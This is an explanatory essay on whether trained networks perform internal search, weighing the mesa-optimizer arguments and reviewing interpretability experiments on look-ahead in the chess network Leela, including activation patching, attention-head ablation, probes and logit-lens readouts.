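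Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, also treats search as a matter of degree, with a process counting as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. The scale runs from A* and similar methods, which often evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, to Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves equations without trying any candidate answers. Human problem-solving is closer to Gauss-Jordan elimination, since people may consider only a few dozen possibilities.

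This is a fair objection to answering only yes or no. A network that compares two moves by looking one ply ahead satisfies claim C, and so does one that compares thousands of long lines, but we shouldn't draw the same conclusions from both. A useful finding would include how many alternatives the network compares, how far ahead it represents them and how often the comparison changes its choice. Some cases are still clear even without a sharp line.

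### Whether training would favour search

Hubinger and colleagues expected some networks to learn search partly because search is compact. The list of turns through one long maze is longer than a general method for finding paths. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce the general method, even if it trained the network on a single maze.

Vendrov replies that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights, doesn't look for short programs. It adjusts a computation of fixed size, such as 50 consecutive steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, and keeps whatever gives the best approximate answers. Search takes up computation that the network could have used for a better direct policy. Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for this, and conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

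johnswentworth's essay gives two reasons to expect search anyway. One is that relaxation produces heuristics for many different problems, so a network that had learned to relax problems wouldn't need a separate set of stored patterns for each goal. The other is that search problems contain smaller search problems. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can do both.

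Vendrov found the point about heuristics strong and wrote that the essay had made something like A* seem substantially more likely to appear in trained networks. Vendrov answered that the point about smaller problems applies only to recurrent networks, because a transformer can't send a subproblem back through the same layers. The disagreement about compactness remained. Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suggested that the two might be nearly equivalent. His reason was that networks with fewer independent features seem to occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov agreed that such a result would be a crux.

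These arguments can't settle whether a particular network searches, but they help narrow down where to look. Vendrov makes an exception for problems with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where stored patterns help little. Recurrence removes the other main obstacle. A recurrent network trained on varied puzzles, like the Sokoban network discussed below, is therefore a much better place to look for learned search than a transformer producing one word of ordinary text.

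### Tests and what their outcomes would mean

Most experiments begin by testing what information a network contains. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes planning information that a probe can read from information that changes the output when researchers patch it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds a further condition. A language model reading about the capital of Texas may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model evidently uses it. But the model plans backward from "Austin" only if the representation also causes the words that lead up to it, such as "is". These tests are needed because a model can produce good output without planning. Earlier research found clear evidence that the language model Claude plans backward from its rhymes, but *Detecting and Characterizing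 Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that another model, Gemma-2-2B, managed the same task by improvising.

Even this stricter condition establishes only look-ahead, not claim C, because a single planned word has no competing candidates. A checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), written for networks trained by reward, comes closer to establishing claim C. It covers whether a network can extend several partial plans in parallel and whether it revises a plan whose route is blocked or inferior. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a relevant mechanism in a Sokoban network, where two paths compete and the winner suppresses the other.

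Editing a move's score gives ambiguous evidence of competition between moves. Suppose a network appears to score move A at 0.7 and move B at 0.6, and a researcher raises B's score to 0.8. If the network then plays B, the higher score may have decided the choice, or the edit may have inserted a signal that means "play B". A more convincing experiment changes something the network represents as a consequence of the move. If the network represents a reply that refutes B, the researcher can remove that reply, then check whether B's score rises and whether that rise changes the choice.

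Changing a system's goal to test for search can produce both false positives and false negatives. A thermostat responds correctly to a new target temperature without searching. A* with a table of distances to one town would still be searching if given a different destination, but the table would now guide it poorly.

Errors that grow with solution length are also ambiguous. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) assumes that the depth of search a transformer can recover in one pass is at most proportional to its number of layers. If that is right, a searching network should start to fail at a certain depth, and a similar network with more layers should start to fail at a greater depth. A network relying on stored patterns should instead fail on rare combinations. Comparing common and rare combinations of the same depth could therefore help distinguish the two,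 though a searching network may also evaluate unfamiliar positions less accurately.

Negative results need particular caution because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, experimenters who mean to test whether a network considers candidates usually test only whether it stores them in a form their method can detect.

| Test | What a positive result would show | What a negative result would show |
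|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read future moves or states, clearly better than a baseline? | The information is present, perhaps only as a by-product | It is absent, or in a form the probe can't read |
| Does changing this information change the output as predicted? | The network uses it, which supports look-ahead, possibly along one line | The information is a by-product, or a backup component made up for the change |
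| Does the network represent the consequences of options it rejects? | It has the material for a comparison, but may not compare | It follows one line at most, or its alternatives are of another kind, such as threats |
| Does the same component score different future states, and do those scores decide the choice? | Together with represented alternatives, strong evidence for claim C | The scores come from stored patterns, or different layers hold separate copies of the evaluation |
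| Does extra computation improve answers to hard problems? | The network refines its answer in stages, though perhaps only a single plan | It doesn't work in stages, had already finished, or never learned to use extra steps |
| Does the network plan well for a changed goal? | The goal is separate from the rest of the computation; the evidence for search is stronger if training never included that goal | It has no general search, but it may have one built around a fixed goal |
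| Do errors grow with the depth of the solution? | Little by itself, since limited search and stored patterns both predict it | The problems have a shortcut, or lie within the depth the network can handle |

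## Testing a chess network for look-ahead

Chess puzzles are useful for finding future moves inside a network because each has a known winning line, which tells the experimenter which moves to look for. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used puzzles to test whether the chess network Leela represents the later moves of the winning line, and whether its choice of first move depends on those representations (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They switched off Leela's external search, so every move came from a single forward pass.

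### How Leela represents a position

The Leela network in the study is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It holds a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model holds a list of numbers for each token. The input for a square gives the piece on it and the other squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so Leela's designers supplied part of the geometry of chess in advance.

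*Attention heads* pass information between squares. For each receiving square, a head computes 64 weights, one for every square it could copy from, for a total of 4,096. Leela has 24 heads in each layer and 360 overall, which together compute about 1.5 million weights.

After the last layer, the network scores each legal move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the *target square*. This led the researchers to hypothesize that if Leela stores the present move on the squares involved, it might store future moves on their squares too.

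Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game. The researchers trained it further to work from the current position alone, because otherwise they would have had to invent a believable history for every position they altered. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues searched for positions that are hard to play well without looking ahead, since they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a winning line of at least three plies (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move). They then filtered the puzzles by three conditions, using Leela and a much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters.

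| Condition | Reason | Puzzles it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The weak network gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | The moves should be hard to find | Those with a move that a small network finds plausible |
| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | The researchers then know which line to look for | Those that Leela fails |
| The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | There should be only one continuation | Those with several plausible replies |

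About 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, met all three conditions. Jenner explains in a forum post, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small. Removing the puzzles that the weak network could solve made the results clearer at once.

The conditions also changed the mix of puzzles. The first two plies land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The selected puzzles also have only one good line, so they can test whether Leela follows a line but not whether it compares several.

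### Choosing the corrupted positions

Activation patching requires a second position to take activations from. When the researchers used a random puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important because almost everything differed between the two positions. They needed a *corrupted* position, which differs from the original by a small change that makes the winning move bad for a reason that is hard to spot.

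They measured effects in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a network gives a move. For each puzzle, their program generated a few hundred legal candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It then narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Keep only the changes that bring Leela's probability for the original best move below 10%.
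2. Discard those that lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, which would take a probability of 5% to about 4%. This removes obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the target square.
3. Discard those that make the position much better for the player. They often work by making some other move very strong, such as the capture of a queen.
4. From the remaining changes, choose the one that alters the weak network's move probabilities least.

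The choices of puzzles and corruptions therefore both favour whatever Leela computes and the weak network doesn't. This could be look-ahead, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could also store many more patterns.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The corrupted position differs at h6, between h4 and the king. A piece there would block the rook's check, so White would have given up the knight without getting checkmate.

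To test which information Leela needs, the researchers copied activations from the corrupted run into the original run, one square at a single layer each time, and measured how much the log odds of the knight move fell.

In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the positions differ on that square. The most important square was h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers.

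The importance of h4 is interesting because the two positions don't differ there. Its list starts out the same in both runs, so patching it can matter later only if the network has copied something there that depends on h6. This makes sense if Leela is working backward from the checkmate, since whether the knight should go to g6 depends on whether a rook on h4 gives mate, which in turn depends on h6. But a stored pattern for this combination would also have to take both h4 and h6 into account.

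The same sequence appears on average across the 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third ply lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the corrupted square and the target squares of the first and third plies. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever of 61 others has the largest effect.

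The square of the second ply, the opponent's reply, does not show similar importance of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move look worse.

### The head that links the third ply to the first

If the third ply influences the choice of the first, information has to move from the third ply's target square to the first ply's. The researchers patched one attention head at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that copies information between these squares in that direction, from h4 to g6 in the example.

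They then set that single weight to zero. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's position in the network also fits the patching results, in which the third ply's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first ply's square dominates after layer 12.

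General damage to the network can't explain such a large effect from changing one number in 1.5 million. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles. In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said some puzzles showed basically no effect even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these puzzles and thought they could explain each one, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers. Leela may use other heads in those puzzles, or it may not look ahead in them at all.

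Other heads seem to work out what the third ply would lead to. The researchers inspected attention weights and found 22 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, 27 that resemble a bishop's and 29 that resemble a rook's. In the puzzles with more than three plies, they took the heads for the piece that moves on the third ply and blocked them from carrying any information out of its target square, except to the square the piece comes from. In the knight example, this would mean blocking the rook heads from copying anything out of h4, except to d4. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but these heads could no longer pass on what the rook attacks from there.

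The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This experiment comes closest of any in the paper to claim C's requirement that a network represent what would follow from a move, because it concerns what a piece would do on a square it hasn't yet reached.

### Reading the third ply with a probe

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third ply's target square. It uses the same kind of comparison between squares as an attention head. If t is the first ply's target square, the probe gives every square y the score

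score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t),

where h_y and h_t are the lists of 768 numbers for the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices that shorten each list to 32 numbers. The outer dot multiplies the shortened lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A constant in the original formula changes every score equally, so it doesn't affect the answer. The probe chooses the square with the highest score, and a similar probe then finds the square that the piece comes from.

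The probe, trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest, found the right target square 92% of the time using activations from after layer 12. A random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time. The same probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15%, so the probe could not have worked out most of the answers by itself. Accuracy could reach 92% only because the filters kept puzzles with one clear continuation.

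The team could not show that Leela uses the information the probe extracts. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but that random changes can do as much harm. The team also had no experiment in which adding such a direction made Leela choose a particular different move. The causal evidence therefore has to come from the patching and ablation results, though connecting those with future moves takes more interpretation.

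### Positions beyond the selected puzzles

Two further checks support the result. Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the patching and ablation experiments using Leela's estimate of the chance of winning instead of the probability of the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the three tests to 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favor the right move but its final output does not. It found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller causal effects and a probe accuracy of up to 79%, so the signs of look-ahead are not limited to puzzles that Leela gets right.

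The effects depend on the type of puzzle and are generally much weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first two plies land on different squares. The result for L12H12 reverses there, with the single weight mattering less than the other 4,095 together. The head may have a different function in these positions.

We also know little about ordinary positions. In a comment on the forum post, Jenner gave an informal impression that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Jenner added that much of Leela's strength comes from making very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. Leela could therefore look ahead in difficult tactical positions even if most of its playing strength comes from something else.

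### Longer lines and other types of puzzle

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by the squares where the plies land, numbered in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because its first two plies land on g6 and its third on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three plies land on different squares.

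For lines of three and five plies, the importance of the last target square follows the same ranking.

| Last three plies | Three-ply type | Five-ply example | Effect of patching the last target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player takes the piece that the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

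The ranking holds less clearly for the seventh ply. Cruz concludes that Leela probably uses similar mechanisms for plies at different distances. This would make sense for a general look-ahead procedure, since a capture works the same way whether it happens on the second ply or the fourth. But L12H12 doesn't always behave as the ranking predicts, for example in 12334 and 12344 puzzles.

The seventh ply seems to be close to the limit. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-ply puzzles, using looser conditions because there were fewer to choose from. Patching the seventh ply's square had a small effect in most types of puzzle. In the type that Cruz probed, the probe read this square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. (The seventh ply is the player's fourth move, counting the one that Leela is about to choose.)

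A probe can also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies has no strong effect when they differ from the squares of the player's moves. This leaves a gap in the evidence for search, since minimax depends on the opponent's replies. Leela may use them in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect, or the information may be a by-product that Leela doesn't use.

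Different types of puzzle also depend on different heads. L12H12 is the most important head for 112 puzzles but has a weaker role in the other three-ply types. Two heads in layer 11 matter more when all three plies land on one square. No single head stands out for 122 or 123 puzzles. L12H12 matters more when the line leads to checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. Leela seems to have several partly specialised mechanisms, whereas a conventional chess program would apply one search procedure to all these positions. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela's mechanisms amount to planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

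### Do alternative lines compete?

In the forum post, Jenner describes one way a network could look ahead without searching. It could follow one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, pick a safe move without examining where that move leads. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence when the paper came out.

Some of the evidence comes from a few puzzles that the researchers set up so that two first moves both lead to checkmate. Jenner told Filan that Leela's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves. When they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. We would expect this if Leela gave the position the value of its best move, as minimax does.

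A simple sum could also produce this result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log odds of winning start at −3 and two stored patterns each add 6. The chance of winning is then 99.99% with both patterns, 95% with one, and 5% with neither. Removing either pattern alone makes little difference, even though the calculation doesn't compare moves.

Cruz ran a larger test. It required puzzles in which Leela was undecided between two first moves, A and B, and expected a particular continuation after each. The main conditions were:

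- The winning line has three plies and doesn't end in checkmate.
- Leela gives A and B at least 30% each.
- After each of them, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and then one third ply at least 70%.
- The target squares of the first and third plies are four different squares.
- The corrupted position is suitable for testing both lines.

Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. As expected, patching B's target square made Leela more likely to choose A. More importantly, patching the target square of the third ply in B's line often made A more likely too, and the same happened when A and B were swapped.

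We should be careful about calling this competition. Leela's final step converts scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even if A's score stays the same. If both moves start at 50% and B's score falls by 1, A rises to 73%. The same would happen in a network that scored moves by stored patterns.

Cruz's result still suggests that the scores of both moves depend on squares that their lines reach only on the third ply. A single forward pass would then contain information about two possible futures, including the future of a move Leela doesn't play. L12H12 also seems to carry information backward along each line separately, so at least one component handles both lines.

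The evidence is limited, though. The four puzzle types Cruz plotted contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples. The effects are smaller than those for single lines and vary between types. Cruz notes that in about half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela favored one of the two moves over the other, which may explain some of the weak effects.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* used a different method to look for alternatives in BT4, a larger Leela network. The researchers split the network's computation into *features*, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as an enemy knight or a square that a rook covers. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features whose removal most affected that move's probability. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, an overlap of 7.05%. When one move was clearly the network's top choice,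 they shared about three, an overlap of 1.63%.

The two sets also had little influence on each other. In positions with a clear preference, removing a feature changed later features in the same set by 67.1% on average, but those in the other set by 1.8%. The paper describes this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. But Leela scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on, so we would expect moves on different squares to depend on different features even in a network of stored patterns. The low influence between the sets also suggests the moves compete mainly in the final step, where the scores become probabilities.

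One of the paper's case studies is a more direct test. White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, and the network gives this move a probability of 28.75%. A black rook on the same rank would defend the pawn if a knight on g7 weren't in the way. The researchers took the activation that marks g7 as covered by the rook and copied it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of the queen move fell to 9.32%.

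This is close to the experiment claim C requires, because changing the apparent consequence of a move changes the move's score. But the squares a rook covers depend only on the present position. A network with the stored pattern "don't take defended pawns" would show the same change in score without representing the rook's capture of the queen.

The evidence that Leela searches internally is therefore stronger than it was when Jenner and colleagues had tested only single lines, but it is much weaker than the evidence that Leela looks ahead. The best evidence covers two alternatives, each followed for three plies, in a few hundred positions chosen because Leela's output did not clearly favor either one. Nobody has measured how often comparing lines changes Leela's choice, or shown that Leela uses the same procedure to evaluate the final positions of both lines. A stronger test would change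 only the opponent's reply in the line Leela rejects, so that the rejected move becomes the better one, and check across many positions whether Leela switches to it.

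## Telling look-ahead from stored patterns in chess

The patching, ablation and probe results show that Leela's first move depends on squares that matter only two plies later, but not how the network uses those squares. p.b., writing on the forum LessWrong in 2024, objected that a network of stored patterns would depend on them too.

In comments on the forum post by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. illustrated the objection with the knight sacrifice on g6. A network might first learn that the knight move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Further training would add exceptions for positions where a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or where a black knight on g2 guards h4. This would be a *multi-move pattern*, a stored pattern whose conditions include squares that pieces will need later. Corrupting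 h4 would damage such a pattern just as it would damage look-ahead, because both depend on whether the rook can use that square.

According to p.b., stored patterns and look-ahead differ in how well they generalise. Suppose the training games never included a piece blocking this mate. A network of stored patterns would still recommend the sacrifice, even if it could compute where the bishop can go. A network that looked ahead would compute what follows the rook's check, find the block and reject the sacrifice.

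Jenner saw a continuous range in how broadly a network might generalize. After one example of a bishop blocking a rook's mate on h4, it might apply the pattern only to h4, to the whole h-file, to every rook mate, or even to a rook trapping a queen. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, since some of its attention heads seem to serve the same function in many different positions. But p.b. counted all of these as pattern recognition, however broad, because none of them involves going through the moves to find out what happens.

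### A test on composed puzzles

p.b. used Leela's value output to separate the two accounts. This output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in the same forward pass that chooses the move. If Leela picks the first move of a mating line because it has followed the line to checkmate, it should also predict a win, but its estimated chance of winning could be much lower if it picks the move because similar moves worked in similar positions.

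The test used chess compositions, which people invent as puzzles, so they differ from the positions in Leela's training games. p.b. took 193,704 problems from the website of a German composition society, removed those with made-up rules and checked the rest with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the challenge is to win as fast as possible, which Leela was never trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 puzzles with a single winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

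Leela chose the right first move in just over half of them. But three results looked wrong for a network that calculates:

- Leela solved deep mates more often than shallow ones.
- Its predicted chance of winning was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% in those it missed.
- Even in solved puzzles, the predicted chance fell to zero when White was far behind in material.

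The result on depth is hard to interpret. Short mates probably have more surprising first moves, p.b. suggested, because the composer has fewer moves to make something beautiful. If so, depth and surprise vary together, and the comparison can't isolate depth. In the ordinary mating puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues used, the related network BT4 did worse as the mates got longer. The deep mates are still informative. A mate in five is nine plies long, and Cruz found only weak signs of look-ahead at the seventh ply. When Leela gets such a puzzle right, it probably hasn't followed the line all the way to mate, so something else must be contributing to its choice of move.

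The winning chances are better evidence, and Jenner's reply dealt mainly with them. Jenner guessed that the puzzles were so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, because a natural-looking move happened to be right. A correct move would then be weak evidence that Leela had found the tactic, and we wouldn't expect its predicted chance of winning to be high. The original study had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, to avoid such lucky guesses. p.b. had also thought of this filter, but expected people to complain that it selected the puzzles transformers are bad at.

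Jenner and p.b. partly agreed. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. To p.b., the results were also consistent with a network that relies mostly on patterns and is occasionally helped by look-ahead. They disagreed about whether the test could rule out a substantial contribution from look-ahead, and Jenner thought that a narrow set of very hard puzzles couldn't do that.

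They also disagreed about how a network would change as it learned to search. In p.b.'s view, a network that learns a general algorithm needs less stored knowledge and should start to lose it, as happens in some toy tasks. Jenner described a range from a pure lookup table to brute-force search, and saw no point on it where a network would start to lose stored knowledge.

### Reading a move from every layer

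Testing only Leela's outputs treats the forward pass as a single step. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) instead read a move preference from every layer. They have since revised and extended the paper as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

To read layer 5, for example, the researchers run the network normally up to that layer and replace everything the later layers would add with zeros. They keep the later layers' rescaling of the numbers, so that Leela's last step, which scores the moves, receives something close to its usual input. The result is the move Leela would choose if the later layers added nothing. This technique, called the *logit lens*, was originally developed for language models.

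The logit lens can miss information that a layer holds in a form the last step can't decode, so a move missing from the readout may still be present in the network. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) gives an extreme example from a language model that writes out its reasoning about chess. At layer 28, the plain logit lens recovered the piece the model was about to mention roughly 0% of the time, while a lens that first translates the activations into the final layer's form recovered it roughly 94% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues avoided the usual trained translators because these are trained to match the final output, which would hide any disagreement between the layers.

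The readouts then played each other, with 400 games for each pair. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last.

| Move read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 3 | 832 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, slowly from layer 5 to layer 11, and then very quickly. The last three layers add 1,151 of the 1,917 points. The jump begins at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12. This fits the idea that Leela computes features of future moves in the middle layers and uses them late. But a network could also build and apply complicated stored patterns the same way, and many other components change between layers 11 and 14.

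Playing strength rises steadily across the layers, but the ranking of moves often reverses along the way. In 10,000 positions from computer games, a layer's ranking of the moves bears little resemblance to the final ranking until about layer 12. In one puzzle, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h6 with checkmate. The knight move first ranks highest at layer 6, but at layers 9 and 10 a queen check that loses the queen overtakes it. At layer 12 the highest-ranked move, with 52%, is the rook move to h6, which is correct only two plies later. The final output gives the knight move 88%.

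### Puzzles solved midway and lost in the output

Sometimes the right move ranks first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions *forgotten puzzles* and found them in every Leela network they examined.

They collected 8,648 such puzzles from Lichess, using filters like those of the original look-ahead study. A weak network had to give the first move less than 5% probability and the opponent's reply more than 70%. Leela also had to give every later move in the winning line more than 50% once the position arose on the board. Leela can therefore play the rest of the combination but doesn't start it.

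In one of these puzzles, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black at least four pawns behind.

| Move read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

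Leela plays the retreat, which loses. The right move's probability rises 28 percentage points at layer 12, just before it collapses. The 45.7% in the first row probably reflects a general tendency to favor captures with check, since one layer of processing is hardly enough to find a forced mate. A puzzle counts as solved midway if the right move leads at any layer before the last, and some of these early leads may come from similar tendencies rather than look-ahead.

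Still, these puzzles show the same signs of look-ahead as solved ones, though somewhat weaker. In the example, zeroing the single attention weight from the third ply's square to the first ply's square lowers the right move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The connection therefore supports the right move, even though the network gives another move a higher probability.

The researchers counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if patching the third ply's square lowered the right move's odds more than 95% of patches to a random square did. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9% met this standard.

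Look-ahead can be present without affecting the midway answer, so the researchers next tested whether the answer depends on it. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles with look-ahead, the right move still led at layer 13. They cut connections in the network and measured how often that move lost the lead.

| Connections cut | Right move loses the lead |
|---|---|
| Third ply to first, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% |
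| Third ply to first, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

The second head partly compensates when the first is cut. Even with both cut, the right move keeps its lead in more than half of the puzzles. As the researchers point out, information about future moves may reach the first square by other routes, so 44.4% is a lower limit. Stored patterns may also be enough to pick the move in many of the remaining puzzles. We can't determine from this experiment how many of them each explanation covers.

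### Steering against safe play

If look-ahead supports the right move, something else must count against it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which would fit the moves Leela chooses. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

To measure this preference, they used the parts of an old version of Stockfish's evaluation formula that score things like king safety and threats. For a concept c and the move probabilities π read from a layer, they computed

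Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(present position)],

where the sum covers all legal moves m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that lowers it by 10 (invented numbers). Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. On average, early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

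Correlation across layers doesn't show that the preference causes the mistakes, so the researchers changed the preference using *activation steering*. They calculated the direction in the activations that most increases a given preference in the final output, averaged over 10,000 ordinary game positions. Then they added or subtracted a multiple of that direction on all 64 squares at one layer.

The best setting, applied at layer 13, reduces the weight Leela gives to reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that also appeared in the general set. Random directions helped much less on the general puzzles, so an arbitrary disturbance to the network isn't enough to produce the same gain.

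This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers an answer Leela had already computed, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Winning moves in puzzles are usually forcing moves, so steering towards aggressive moves in general would improve the score even if the network had calculated nothing.

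The researchers partly tested this explanation by measuring how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that do this better also tend to steer better. But steering on the opponent's threats worked much better than this relation predicts, so it does more than promote forcing moves. In the puzzles recovered by steering at layer 2, about three quarters of the right move's gain appeared only in the final layer, which suggests that steering mostly weakens the late reversal.

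What the late layers compute remains unclear. Sandmann and colleagues treat the safety preference as a tendency learned from ordinary games, but say they can't describe its mechanism precisely. A network that compared the risky line with a safe one and got the result wrong would also choose safe moves too often, and steering could correct it in the same way. The recovery of 71.7% therefore doesn't show that a stored pattern overrode a search.

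Leela's training targets don't seem to explain these safe moves. When the researchers ran the search that produces those targets on each forgotten puzzle, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training on these positions would have pushed Leela toward the solution. The final layer still adds about 600 rating points overall, and in solved puzzles it is usually closer to the training target than layer 13 is. The mistakes look like a side effect of a correction that helps in most positions.

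### What the value output adds

When the researchers play out a move on the board and run Leela on the resulting position, the value output is more favourable for the position after the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But by making the move, the researchers have done the first ply of the search themselves, and the network only has to evaluate the result. The 97.0% therefore doesn't refute p.b.'s argument that Leela often picks a first move without recognising the win. The relevant comparison is with the value output at the puzzle position.

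| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the right move | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Mean predicted chance of winning, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Mean predicted chance of winning, after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output doesn't reflect the win before the move is played. In the queen capture example, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the move and 99.8% after. So the 97.0% doesn't show that Leela has already computed where the move leads, and it doesn't weaken p.b.'s argument about single forward passes.

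The other figures count against p.b.'s more specific finding. In the compositions, the predicted chance of winning was only about 10 points higher when Leela had the right move, whereas here the gap is 41 points. If, as Jenner suggests, the compositions were too hard and correct answers were often lucky, we would expect a larger gap on puzzles that a weak network can't solve. The two comparisons aren't exactly alike, since the second leaves out puzzles that no layer solved. Solved and forgotten puzzles may also differ in other ways, such as material.

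A moderate predicted chance of winning is also less damning than p.b. assumed. If a player follows fixed move probabilities, a position's value must equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by those probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues checked this for Leela. In forgotten puzzles, the weighted average is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The right move has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to an average win chance of about 75.7%, so it alone contributes 12.8 of the 23 percentage points.

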